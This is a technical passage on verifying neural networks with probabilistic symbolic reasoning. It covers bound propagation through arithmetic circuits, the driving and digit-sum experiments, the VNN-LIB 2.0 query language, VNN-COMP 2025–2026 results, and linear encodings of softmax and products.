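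The circuit computes a multilinear polynomial, so its output is linear in each probability when the others are fixed. A linear function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. So from any point in the box, we can move each probability in turn to one end of its range without lowering the output. This ends at a corner of the box, where every probability is at its lower or upper limit, so the maximum is attained at a corner. The same argument works for the minimum.

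Checking the corners is therefore enough, but there are 2ⁿ of them. Some formulas need no search. In the driving example, with a = 1 − b, the result always rises with b and falls with r and c, so it is obvious which corners to check. The search becomes necessary when the effect of one probability depends on another. The probability that exactly one of two independent symbols is true is

x(1 − y) + y(1 − x).

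Raising x increases this if y is below ½ and decreases it if y is above ½, so the best endpoint of x's range depends on y. In a large formula, such dependencies can link many symbols.

### How hard the exact calculation is

Computing even one weighted model count is hard, because counting the models of a formula is a special case. If all four symbols in the driving example were independent with probability ½, each assignment would have weight 1/16, so a weighted count of 5/16 would mean that the formula has five models. Model counting is the standard example of a problem in the class #P. It is at least as hard as any NP problem, since a formula is satisfiable exactly when its model count is at least one. For logic programs, *DeepProofLog* (2025) proposes avoiding this difficulty by attaching the uncertainty to the steps of a proof search instead of to facts about the world.

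Finding the extremes adds a search over the corners. In the first version of their paper, Manginas and colleagues state that the whole task is NP^#P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that an NP search could solve if it could get answers to #P counting problems instantly. They argue that a solver has to search the corners and compute a weighted model count at each one, but this describes one way to solve the problem and does not rule out an easier one. The published version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), gives the more precise result that a yes-or-no version of the central calculation is NP^PP-complete. PP is the class of problems such as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

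The difficulty appears in a formula where some symbols are choices and the others are coin tosses. The probability of each choice can range from 0 to 1, and the probability of each coin toss is fixed at ½. At a corner, where every choice has probability 0 or 1, the weighted model count is the fraction of coin-toss outcomes that satisfy the formula. The maximum count exceeds ½ exactly when some combination of choices makes the formula true for more than half of the outcomes. Deciding whether such a combination exists is known to be NP^PP-complete.

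Compiling the formula into a circuit in advance moves the counting out of the search. Evaluating each corner then takes one pass through the circuit, and Manginas and colleagues describe the remaining problem for each image as NP. This helps only if the circuit is small enough to store and evaluate.

Even a partial calculation can give guaranteed bounds on the probability. *DPNL* (2026) describes an algorithm, ApproxDPNL, that explores assignments step by step and tracks the probability it has not yet resolved. In the driving example, such a search could begin with "brake", which satisfies the rules and has probability 0.7, so the answer lies between 0.7 and 1. Accelerating at a red light violates the rules and has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which lowers the upper bound to 0.82. If the only question is whether the answer exceeds 0.5, the search can stop after the first step.

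AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) describes a related method for training, which compiles two partial circuits, one for each bound. A single partial circuit can give an accurate probability even when some of its gradients, which training uses to adjust the network, point in the wrong direction. Both methods bound the answer for one fixed set of probabilities. To cover every small change to an image, a verifier would still have to propagate ranges through the calculation.

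### One graph for networks and rules

An arithmetic circuit contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so software that handles neural networks can handle it too. Manginas and colleagues attach the circuit to the networks' outputs and export the result as a single graph in Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX), a standard file format for networks. In the driving example, the graph passes the image to both networks and joins their outputs into one list, from which the circuit takes its inputs. A verifier that reads ONNX processes the rules as a few more layers at the end of a network.

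Manginas and colleagues use interval arithmetic, the simplest method in auto_LiRPA, a verifier based on bound propagation. The method bounds sums and differences as it does inside a network, but products need another rule. If x lies between l₁ and u₁, y lies between l₂ and u₂, and none of these bounds is negative, then xy lies between l₁l₂ and u₁u₂.

This method also handles softmax, because it needs only a valid range for each output, not a linear encoding of the function. Suppose the logit for "brake" lies between 1 and 2.2 and the logit for "accelerate" between 0 and 0.6. The probability of braking is lowest, at 0.60, when the logits are 1 and 0.6, and highest, at 0.90, when they are 2.2 and 0. The probability of accelerating therefore lies between 0.10 and 0.40.

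The amount of computation depends on the size of the graph and hardly at all on ε, because the verifier does the same arithmetic for wide and narrow ranges. It never searches the corners of the box or splits a ReLU into two cases.

Manginas and colleagues call this the first relaxation-based method for probabilistic neuro-symbolic systems. Researchers had already studied certified robustness for networks combined with reasoning. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) cites several examples, including COLEP, which combines probabilistic circuits with conformal prediction, and a 2022 paper on logical reasoning. So the claim to be first is best read as applying to methods that propagate bounds through both the network and the compiled rules.

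### Why the bounds are loose

Take b between 0.6 and 0.9, r between 0.3 and 0.4, and c between 0.1 and 0.2. Since a = 1 − b, the exact limits of the circuit are

lowest: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.792
highest: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.963.

Interval arithmetic knows only that a lies between 0.1 and 0.4. It doesn't know that a is large exactly when b is small, so it combines the lowest values of both, and then the highest:

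lowest: 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.648
highest: 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.152.

The upper limit is above 1, so it isn't a possible probability. The range is still valid, but it is about three times as wide as the exact one.

An exact search of the corners would produce the same error if "accelerate" had its own range. One corner of that four-dimensional box has b = 0.6 and a = 0.1, although a and b should add up to 1. Manginas and colleagues define the exact calculation over such a box, with a separate interval for each network output, so solving it exactly would not remove the error unless the solver also received the equation a + b = 1.

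A different formula for the same probability removes the error without any search. The rules fail only if the car accelerates while there is a red light or a car in front, so

p = 1 − (1 − b) · [1 − (1 − r)(1 − c)].

Each probability now appears once. The product (1 − r)(1 − c) lies between 0.48 and 0.63, so the expression in square brackets lies between 0.37 and 0.52. Multiplying by 1 − b gives a range from 0.037 to 0.208, and subtracting this from 1 gives the exact limits, 0.792 and 0.963. How tight the bounds are therefore depends on how the compiler arranges the circuit as well as on what the rules mean.

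Large circuits generally use the same probability many times, and there may be no simple rearrangement that avoids this. For example, if two symbols have probabilities x and y, the formula for "exactly one of the two symbols" uses both x and 1 − x. When x lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and y between 0.3 and 0.7, the exact range is 0.38 to 0.62, but interval arithmetic gives 0.18 to 0.98.

Bounding each network output separately adds further looseness, because it cannot show whether the outputs can reach their extremes together. Even the exact limit of 0.792 requires an image that gives "brake" its lowest probability and both "red light" and "car in front" their highest. The two networks receive the same image, and perhaps no permitted change to it has all three effects.

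An unverified image may therefore still be safe. Suppose b lies between 0.45 and 0.9, with r and c as before. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.498, just below the threshold, so the verifier cannot certify the image, although the true minimum is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.48 = 0.714.

### Adding handwritten digits

Manginas and colleagues used sums of handwritten digits to test how the method handles larger formulas. A network outputs ten probabilities for each digit, and the symbolic part computes the probability of every possible sum. As the number of digits grows, the circuit gets much larger but the network stays the same size. For example, two digits can add up to 17 in two ways, while five digits can do so in 4,335 ways.

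They compared their end-to-end method with a hybrid that also uses interval arithmetic for the network, but then passes the circuit's polynomial to the solver Gurobi to find its exact extremes. The comparison isolates the effect of approximating the symbolic part. They tested two to six digits and perturbations of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, with a limit of 72 hours for each of the 15 settings. The test set of 10,000 images provided 5,000 sums of two digits but only 1,666 sums of six.

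The end-to-end method finished every setting on a single processor thread. The hybrid could use up to 1,024 threads, but it failed in the hardest settings:

- With ε = 0.01 and five or six digits, it did not finish a single sum in 72 hours.
- With ε = 0.001 and six digits, it finished less than 5% of the sums.

Manginas and colleagues plot the average times on a logarithmic scale that extends to 10,000 seconds per sum, but don't print the values. The 72-hour time limit gives a rough idea of how the hybrid's runtime grows with the number of digits at ε = 0.001. The hybrid finished all 2,000 five-digit sums within the limit, which is less than 130 seconds each if it handled them one at a time. It finished at most 83 six-digit sums, which is more than 3,000 seconds each. The sixth digit therefore increased the time per sum at least 20-fold.

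The results for ε = 0.001 show how much precision the faster method loses. The bounds on the probability of the correct sum are averages.

| Digits | Hybrid: bounds | Hybrid: verified | End-to-end: bounds | End-to-end: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871–0.981 | 90.60% | 0.871–0.982 | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815–0.972 | 86.17% | 0.815–0.974 | 86.11% |
| 4 | 0.764–0.962 | 81.33% | 0.763–0.965 | 81.21% |
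| 5 | 0.731–0.928 | 78.31% | 0.716–0.958 | 76.67% |

At five digits, the end-to-end method verified 76.67% of the sums and the hybrid 78.31%, a difference of about 33 sums out of 2,000. The gap is small but grows with circuit size. It is unknown whether it keeps growing at six digits, because the hybrid ran out of time.

Even the hybrid's figure is a lower limit on the share of robust sums, because it uses approximate ranges for the network outputs. Some of the remaining sums were probably wrong even on the original images. The network recognises 98% of single digits, so if its errors are independent, it gets all five digits right in about 0.98⁵ = 90% of cases.

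If a verifier could certify 95.2% of single digits, it would certify every digit in 90.6% of sums of two digits, 86.3% for three, 82.1% for four and 78.2% for five. The hybrid's results are within a percentage point of these figures, so in this benchmark, verifying the sum may establish little more than verifying each digit separately would. Changing one digit changes the answer, which leaves almost no room for the logic to compensate for a doubtful digit.

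Manginas and colleagues also wanted to compare their method with Marabou, but the version they used did not support softmax or the operations that select entries from a list of outputs. They therefore ran Marabou on the digit network alone to check whether small changes could alter the predicted digit. This took an average of 314 seconds per image over 100 images. The test left out the addition and the probabilities, so this is not a running time for the full problem. It is also not a like-for-like comparison, because Marabou searches for an exact result and interval arithmetic gives a loose one. Manginas and colleagues call the figure indicative and do not state the perturbation size they used.

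### Driving with two networks

The other experiment applied the two driving rules to real dashcam footage from ROAD-R, a dataset of 22 annotated videos. Manginas and colleagues took a frame every two seconds and kept those in which the vehicle obeys the rules, either moving forward with no red light or stopped car ahead, or standing still at a red light or behind a stopped car. This left 3,143 images of 240 by 320 pixels with three colour channels, or 230,400 numbers per image. They trained an object detector and an action selector, each with six layers, on 80% of the frames. On the remaining frames, the detector was 97.2% accurate and the selector 96.3%.

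For each test image, the verifier then tried to prove that the rules hold with probability above 0.5 after any change of up to ε to each pixel value.

| Permitted change ε | Verified images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% | 0.091 |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% | 0.092 |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% | 0.091 |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0.092 |

The speed is impressive for images of this size and doesn't depend on ε, but the pixel changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, and the largest change in the table is a quarter of that. Fog, a dirty lens or a different time of day would change the pixels far more.

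Despite the fall to 0%, the system may still follow the rules on some images under a change of 0.001, because verification can also fail when the bounds are too loose. Manginas and colleagues report no search for actual counterexamples, so we can't tell from the table which images failed for this reason and which a small change would turn into violations. Most of the looseness probably comes from the networks, because the circuit has only a few operations. The hybrid method gave nearly identical results here, and Manginas and colleagues offer the same explanation. They suggest tighter forms of bound propagation and certified training, which adjusts a network so that its bounds stay narrow.

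The property is also weaker than it may sound. Like NESAL's stop-sign property, it compares two networks' outputs with each other rather than with the actual road, so it doesn't detect a red light that both networks miss. The threshold of 0.5 is lenient too, since an image can pass even if the system assigns a probability of 0.49 to breaking the rules. That probability comes from the networks' outputs, so it matches the frequency of real violations only if those outputs are well calibrated and the independence assumptions hold.

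## Multi-network queries on current verifiers

Some of the obstacles in the earlier cases came from the solver or its file format, not from the property. Xie and colleagues had to modify Marabou to handle several networks in one query, and Manginas and colleagues joined two networks and a circuit into a single ONNX graph. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version of VNN-LIB, the common query language of network verifiers, assumes one network with one input and one output.

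Engineers got around this by changing the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes several cases. In one, the property compared a taxiing controller's output with a linear function of its inputs, so the engineers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. In another, about power grids, they built sines and cosines into the network because the query language had none. Roy and colleagues object to the related practice of merging several networks into one. The merged file is not what runs in the deployed system, and the solver cannot reuse bounds between two copies of the same network.

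### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues gives its theory. A query first declares its networks and then lists assertions about their variables. The main additions are:

- A query can declare several networks, each with any number of inputs and outputs. Every input and output has a shape and a numeric type, such as 32-bit floating point.
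- The keyword "equal-to" marks a second use of the same network, which monotonicity requires. The keyword "isomorphic-to" marks a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a retrained version.
- Assertions can refer to values in hidden layers.
- Assertions can multiply variables together as well as add and subtract them.

In Komendantskaya's example of one car following another, the gap must exceed v²/(2B). The language has no division, but it does have multiplication, so for a positive braking rate B the condition can be written as 2 · B · gap > v · v.

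A query asks whether any inputs make all the assertions true. Stating this precisely is harder than for an ordinary SMT formula, because the networks are in separate ONNX files and ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list what a network format has to supply, including its numeric types and the function each network computes, and define the query language in terms of that list. A new release of ONNX then changes only the list's contents. They also wrote the whole definition in Agda, which checks that its parts fit together. Proofs about a solver or a compiler can refer to this exact definition, although it does not show that any solver follows it.

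### The stop-sign property as a query

Suppose an image has only two pixels. The network f scores the actions left, right, accelerate and decelerate in that order, and g scores "yes" and "no" for a stop sign. After a line that states the version, the query reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output A real [4]))
(declare-network g
  (declare-input Z real [2])
  (declare-output S real [2]))

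(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)
             (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (== X[0] Z[0]) (== X[1] Z[1])))
(assert (>= S[0] S[1]))
(assert (or (>= A[0] A[3]) (>= A[1] A[3]) (>= A[2] A[3])))
```

The assertions limit the pixel values, give both networks the same image, require g to output "yes", and require some other action to score at least as high as "decelerate". If no image satisfies all four, the property holds. Xie and colleagues gave the same negated formula to their modified Marabou, but any verifier that accepts two networks can now read it. Making the two input images equal takes one equation per pixel value, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels needs 3,072 equations.

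Vehicle's low query for the car in the crosswind, which requires 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75, takes one line besides the limits on the readings:

```
(assert (<= (+ (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1]) Y[0]) 2.75))
```

The language still has no quantifiers, so it cannot express that for every position there is some speed at which a controller brakes. If the choices are finite, an engineer can write them all out, as VenMAS does, but the aircraft study would need 62 copies of the state for five steps. The language also has no notion of time, so each step needs its own declarations.

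A query also cannot choose a network according to a computed value. One competition benchmark is based on a database index in which one network picks the next, and it avoids this problem by using a single larger network instead. VerticalCAS has the same structure as the index, with nine networks per aircraft. A query could declare all nine and select among their outputs with "or", but the solver would then have to analyse all nine.

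All variables belong to networks, so Vehicle's compiler still has to eliminate quantities in units such as metres. Translators like Vehicle and VenMAS are therefore still necessary, but many of their queries no longer need a special solver.

### Results of the 2026 competition

The annual VNN-COMP tests verifiers on shared benchmarks and hardware of equal cost. In 2026, α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries. In 2025, when only seven tools took part, α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

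Vibecheck is new. According to Ladner and colleagues, a team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. NeuralSAT fell to fourth place, largely because of penalties. A correct answer earns 10 points, and an incorrect one, or a reported violation without a valid counterexample, loses 150. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on a benchmark of sentence classifiers and scored nothing there. If it had answered "unknown" in those cases, it would have narrowly beaten PyRAT.

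Marabou did not compete in either year, although its developers contributed a benchmark. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes support for more than ten types of non-linear constraint, whereas the first version handled only ReLU and maximum. Vehicle's documentation still uses Marabou in the example command. Without a recent common test, nobody can say how it compares with the leading verifiers, and the 314 seconds per digit that Manginas and colleagues measured is a poor guide to exact verification in general. One 2026 benchmark uses classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons for digits, house numbers and small photographs. With about 30 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each answered 152 of 180. Three tools also answered all 186 queries about the collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex paper, although some of these queries originally took days.

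Every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions of VNN-LIB, and tools could use the old version if they did not support something in the new one. Four benchmarks in the extended track existed only in the new version. Each has 50 queries, and the table shows how many the three leading tools answered.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
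| Non-linear adaptive cruise control | 50 | 49 | 49 | 34 proofs, 16 counterexamples |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu networks | 50 | 38 | 40 | 46 proofs, 4 counterexamples |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu networks | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 counterexamples |
| Smart turn, multimodal | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 counterexamples |

Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these benchmarks, so the benchmarks' names are the main clue to their content. The 46 proofs about isomorphic networks are the best evidence that a current verifier can prove relations between networks. If these networks have the usual 300 ReLUs each, a pair has 600, compared with 210 for the largest pair in the NESAL experiments, where the solver only had to find counterexamples. The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence because they also involve only counterexamples. Only four of the thirteen tools answered any of the isomorphic queries,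 so support is still narrow.

PyRAT's developers attribute their results on such queries to zonotopes, which express each value as a sum of shared unknowns. Suppose two networks both return their input x, which lies between −1 and 1. If each output is bounded by its own interval, the outputs could differ by up to 2. A zonotope represents both outputs with the same unknown, so the difference is exactly 0.

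### Controllers in a single query

VNN-LIB cannot express time, but this matters less when a proof by induction needs only one step. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a neural safety certificate, a network that marks a set of states as safe, is valid. Every marked state must obey the safety constraints, and no step from a marked state may leave the set. The proof about Vehicle's car uses the same principle. The benchmark combines the certificate, the controller and the system's dynamics into one network. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT answered all 12 queries, which covered systems with two to six state variables.

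Another benchmark concerns the stability of a quadrotor in two dimensions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 80 of its queries, and no other tool answered more than nine. A small ReLU network approximates the real dynamics, so the proofs apply only to that approximation. In both benchmarks, somebody also had to supply a certificate for the induction, which VenMAS's users do not need to do.

### How splitting cases makes bound propagation complete

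Bound propagation alone is fast but incomplete, so α,β-CROWN combines it with branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose to settle a query, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the query into two cases, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. It computes new bounds for each case and splits any case that the new bounds don't settle.

For example, interval arithmetic gave an upper limit of 2 for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1. If the first neuron is active, x lies between 0 and 1, so the first term is at most 1 and the second is 0. If it is inactive, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim that it never exceeds 1.5.

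In a deeper network, the condition "this neuron is active" is not a simple range for the inputs, so the verifier has to carry it through the calculation. Suppose the verifier is computing an upper bound on −x in the case x ≥ 0, with x between −1 and 1. Ignoring the condition gives 1. But when x ≥ 0, adding βx for any β ≥ 0 cannot lower the value, so an upper bound on −x + βx is also valid for −x. With β = 1 the expression is always 0, which is the exact maximum of −x in this case. The β in the tool's name refers to this multiplier. The α refers to slopes in the ReLU relaxation. For an unstable neuron with input z, the line αz is a valid lower bound on the output for any α between 0 and 1, and the verifier adjusts these slopes to tighten the result.

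Fixing every neuron leaves a linear problem with an exact answer, and the number of cases is finite, so the search always ends. Kaulen and colleagues describe PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks in this sense. The search still takes exponential time in the worst case, but good bounds settle most cases long before every neuron is fixed, and a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also passes a MILP with tight bounds to Gurobi.

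Comparing α,β-CROWN with a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple gives a rough idea of what splitting adds. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then propagates bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which α,β-CROWN is also built on, but it never splits a neuron. On the collision-avoidance networks, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139. Over the whole regular track, the numbers were 544 and 1,982. α,β-CROWN has other refinements too, so splitting may not account for the whole difference.

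For functions that are not piecewise linear, α,β-CROWN splits the range of a function's input instead. For a sigmoid with an input between 0 and 1, splitting at 0.5 replaces the box from 0.50 to 0.73 with two smaller ones, from 0.50 to 0.62 and from 0.62 to 0.73. The method also handles tanh, sines and the softmax inside transformers. But because the boxes never become exact, the verifier may never prove a property that holds with no margin. On small vision transformers, α,β-CROWN proved robustness to a change of one brightness step for 123 of 200 images, from a set that excluded the easiest ones.

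The leading tools begin with a relaxation and split only as far as they need to, so the older contrast between exact but slow solvers and fast but incomplete relaxations no longer describes them. That contrast still describes the experiments of Manginas and colleagues.

Some queries are still too hard for current verifiers. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 queries about image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Another benchmark has 45 queries about German traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.8 million parameters, most of whose weights are limited to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 36 of these queries, and no tool proved robustness for any of the 45. These classifiers are much closer to a usable stop-sign detector than the networks in the NESAL experiments, but a verifier that can accept such a detector as input may still be unable to prove anything about it.

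### Real numbers and floating point

VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the user choose between the real arithmetic that many verifiers assume and the rounded arithmetic of the deployed network. The type "real" in the stop-sign query lets the solver ignore rounding, and Roy and colleagues state that the result may then be unsound for the deployed network. With a type such as "float32", the answer must hold for the rounded arithmetic. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not say so for graphics processors.

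The competition used to accept counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints slightly. Suppose a network's output never exceeds 0.99995 and the property is that it stays below 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 an output of 0.99995 counts as a counterexample, so the judges could have accepted both answers as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and sort the result into two classes:

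- If the outputs also satisfy the query exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof receives a penalty.
- If they satisfy it only within 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample does not refute anyone else's proof.

The cruise-control results appear to contain such a case. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries and reported 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17. Each of these two must therefore have reported a counterexample on at least one query where α,β-CROWN reported that none exists, yet no tool received a penalty. A counterexample that passed only within the tolerance would explain this.

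Nobody applies the same check to proofs. The tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 vision-transformer queries, in about a second each where times are listed, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points whether or not its reasoning was sound. SobolBox reports a property as proved when sampling and optimisation find no violation, a method its developer calls unsound. Ladner and colleagues list machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

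VenMAS has a related problem because it runs Gurobi with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. An error of a millionth of a foot is harmless in a constraint on the aircraft's altitude, but an equally small error may matter when comparing two advisories' scores, because the pilot's action depends on which score is higher. If rounding reverses the order of two almost equal scores, the pilot may accelerate at 9.33 feet per second squared instead of not at all, which changes the aircraft's height by about 4.7 feet after one second. The solver's tolerance does not reliably cover such reversals, because a single rounding can put a 32-bit number near 100 off by almost 4 × 10⁻⁶, and a network with seven hidden layers rounds many times before it produces a score.

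## Which statements about probability each encoding can express

Manginas and colleagues give a reason for their claim that NESAL, Vehicle and VenMAS cannot verify probabilistic reasoning. The three specification languages, they write, "lack a general-purpose reasoning engine, as well as formal probabilistic semantics". But auto_LiRPA, the verifier in their own method, has neither. A compiler turns the rules into a circuit beforehand, and auto_LiRPA only has to bound additions, subtractions and multiplications. Whether a tool can verify probabilistic reasoning therefore depends on the arithmetic it can handle, which differs from one statement to another. Five statements cover the range:

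- One class scores above another.
- A sigmoid or softmax output exceeds a threshold.
- A conclusion drawn from several uncertain symbols has a probability above 0.5.
- A random input violates the property with a probability below 1%.
- A run over time fails with a probability below 1%.

The thresholds on outputs and conclusions apply to numbers that the system computes, while the two 1% statements are about how often something happens, whatever the system computes.

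### Scores and sigmoid thresholds

Comparing two classes takes one linear inequality between their logits, s₁ > s₂. All three tools handle it exactly, and VenMAS uses it whenever a network selects an advisory.

A threshold on a sigmoid output is also linear, although the sigmoid itself is not. The sigmoid always rises, so it has an inverse, which Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, write as ln(p/(1 − p)). Therefore

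σ(s) > τ exactly when s > ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

For τ = 0.9, the right-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.197. A detector gives "red light" a probability above 0.9 exactly when its logit s exceeds that number, so the verifier can drop the sigmoid and bound the logit. Since ln 9 is irrational, an engineer would ask the solver to prove the slightly stronger bound s > 2.198.

A softmax over two classes works the same way, because p₁ = σ(s₁ − s₂). The action selector in the driving example gives "brake" a probability above 0.9 exactly when the logit for "brake" exceeds the logit for "accelerate" by more than 2.197.

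This works only for one output at a time. The constraint "the probabilities of a red light and a car add up to more than 1.2" is linear in the two probabilities, but it is not equivalent to any linear inequality in the two logits.

### Softmax with three or more classes

With more classes, class i has a probability above τ exactly when

Σ over j ≠ i: exp(sⱼ − sᵢ) < (1 − τ)/τ.

With three classes, a softmax probability threshold of 0.5 isn't a linear constraint on the logits, because its boundary is curved. Logits of 0, −0.36 and −1.20 give the first class a probability of 1/(1 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.5, and swapping the last two logits gives the same result. If the boundary were linear, the midpoint between these two points, with logits of 0, −0.78 and −0.78, would also give 0.5, but it gives 0.52.

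Linear constraints can still bound the softmax threshold from both sides. With n classes, class i has a probability above τ if its logit exceeds every other logit by more than ln((n − 1)τ/(1 − τ)). To have such a probability, it must lead every other class by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For ten classes and τ = 0.9, these leads are about 4.39 and 2.20. NESAL's tool or Vehicle could therefore prove that the probability stays above 0.9 by proving a lead of 4.40 over every other class, or refute it by finding an input where the lead over some class is below 2.19. Results between those values are inconclusive. Such a proof gives a lower bound on the softmax probability, which NESAL's linear confidence score does not.

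*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) adds a linear relaxation of softmax to Marabou. The property it verifies is that if the network's highest probability for an input x exceeds κ, every input close to x gets the same class. This covers all pairs of inputs, so the query contains two copies of the network. The threshold κ is needed because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close, so any network with such a boundary would otherwise fail. With the threshold, such a pair violates the property only if the highest probability for at least one of the two inputs exceeds κ. A fairness version compares people who differ in a sensitive attribute.

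As with any relaxation, a proof is valid but a counterexample may be spurious. Athavale and colleagues also use binary search to find the lowest κ for which the tool can prove the property. They tested the method on four networks trained on public datasets and obtained both proofs and counterexamples.

Marabou can handle softmax probabilities, but only approximately. *Marabou 2.0* lists softmax and products of two variables among Marabou's constraints, but the solver handles both only through relaxations. Its complete search covers linear and piecewise linear constraints, and its mode for gradually refining other functions covers only the sigmoid and tanh. Manginas and colleagues report that Marabou did not support softmax in their full system, so that failure is a gap in one version of the software.

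### Conclusions from several uncertain symbols

If a, b, c and r are the probabilities of "accelerate", "brake", "car in front" and "red light", the probability that the driving rules hold is b + a(1 − c)(1 − r). Vehicle's language can define this as a function:

```
rulesHold a b c r = b + a * (1 - c) * (1 - r)
```

An engineer could declare both networks and require the function to exceed 0.5 for every image in a region. The language has arithmetic and higher-order functions, so the engineer could write the weighted model count as a sum over the assignments that satisfy the rules. But when Vehicle compiles this specification for Marabou, it reports an error because the sum multiplies a, c and r by one another. For training, according to Daggitt and colleagues, any well-typed specification can become a loss function, depending on the differentiable logic, so Vehicle could train the networks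 towards a property that it cannot compile for verification.

Vehicle rejects this property because of the products, not because the numbers are probabilities. For example, the probability that the digit is even is the sum of five outputs of one softmax. Vehicle would accept this sum because it is linear in the outputs, though the solver would still have to handle the softmax.

NESAL's definition is broader than its tool. Xie and colleagues define the language as a fragment of first-order logic over the reals and let each neuron have its own activation function. A neuron that squares its input is enough to compute a product, since

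rc = ((r + c)² − (r − c)²)/4.

For 0.6 and 0.8, the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 gives (1.96 − 0.04)/4 = 0.48. An arithmetic circuit can therefore serve as a specification network, and a NESAL property can require its output to exceed 0.5. The modified Marabou that NESAL's tool uses could not decide such a property exactly, but a general SMT solver that accepts products could in principle.

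VenMAS accepts only piecewise linear functions, so it would need an approximation of the product. Replacing the curve x² with straight segments 0.1 wide overestimates it by at most 0.0025, so the formula above gives the product to within about 0.0006. The driving rules need two multiplications, so the total error is at most about 0.0013. If the approximate probability always exceeds 0.502, the true one always exceeds 0.5. The same approximation could serve as a specification network in NESAL or an extra network in Vehicle. The softmax and sigmoids would also need approximations, and their errors would have to be added to the margin. None of the three papers tries this.

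VNN-LIB 2.0 can state the property without any approximation, because the grammar that Roy and colleagues define includes multiplication. Suppose the action selector's outputs A are the probabilities of braking and accelerating, and the detector's outputs D are those of a red light and a car. The search for a counterexample then needs one assertion besides the limits on the image:

```
(assert (<= (+ A[0] (* A[1] (- 1.0 D[0]) (- 1.0 D[1]))) 0.5))
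```

Manginas and colleagues instead put the circuit inside the network file. The property is then a linear bound on a single output, and the solver has to handle the circuit's products as part of the network. Manginas and colleagues say this format is compatible in principle with Marabou, which seems to conflict with their statement that tools built on Marabou cannot handle probabilistic reasoning.

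### Replacing a product with linear envelopes

A MILP cannot contain the product of two continuous variables, but it can contain linear limits on that product. Suppose a change to the image, measured by t between 0 and 1, makes a red light more probable and a car less probable:

r = 0.3 + 0.1t,  c = 0.2 − 0.1t.

The task is to prove that "red light or car" has a probability below 0.5. If the two are independent, that probability is r + c − rc, which equals 1 − (1 − r)(1 − c).

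Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of r (0.3 to 0.4) and c (0.1 to 0.2). Its upper bound is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, so the proof fails. That bound combines the highest r with the highest c, which never occur together.

McCormick envelopes replace the product rc with a new variable w and constrain w by linear inequalities. Since r is at least 0.3 and c is at least 0.1, the product (r − 0.3)(c − 0.1) is never negative. Multiplying it out gives

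w ≥ 0.1r + 0.3c − 0.03.

The upper ends of the ranges give (0.4 − r)(0.2 − c) ≥ 0, and so

w ≥ 0.2r + 0.4c − 0.08.

Pairing a lower end with an upper end gives two more inequalities, which limit w from above. All four are linear, so a solver can use them together with the equations for r and c. Here both lower limits reduce to w ≥ 0.06 − 0.02t. Since r + c is always 0.5, the probability is 0.5 − w, which is at most 0.44 + 0.02t and so never exceeds 0.46. The exact probability is 0.44 + 0.01t + 0.01t², whose maximum is also 0.46, at t = 1.

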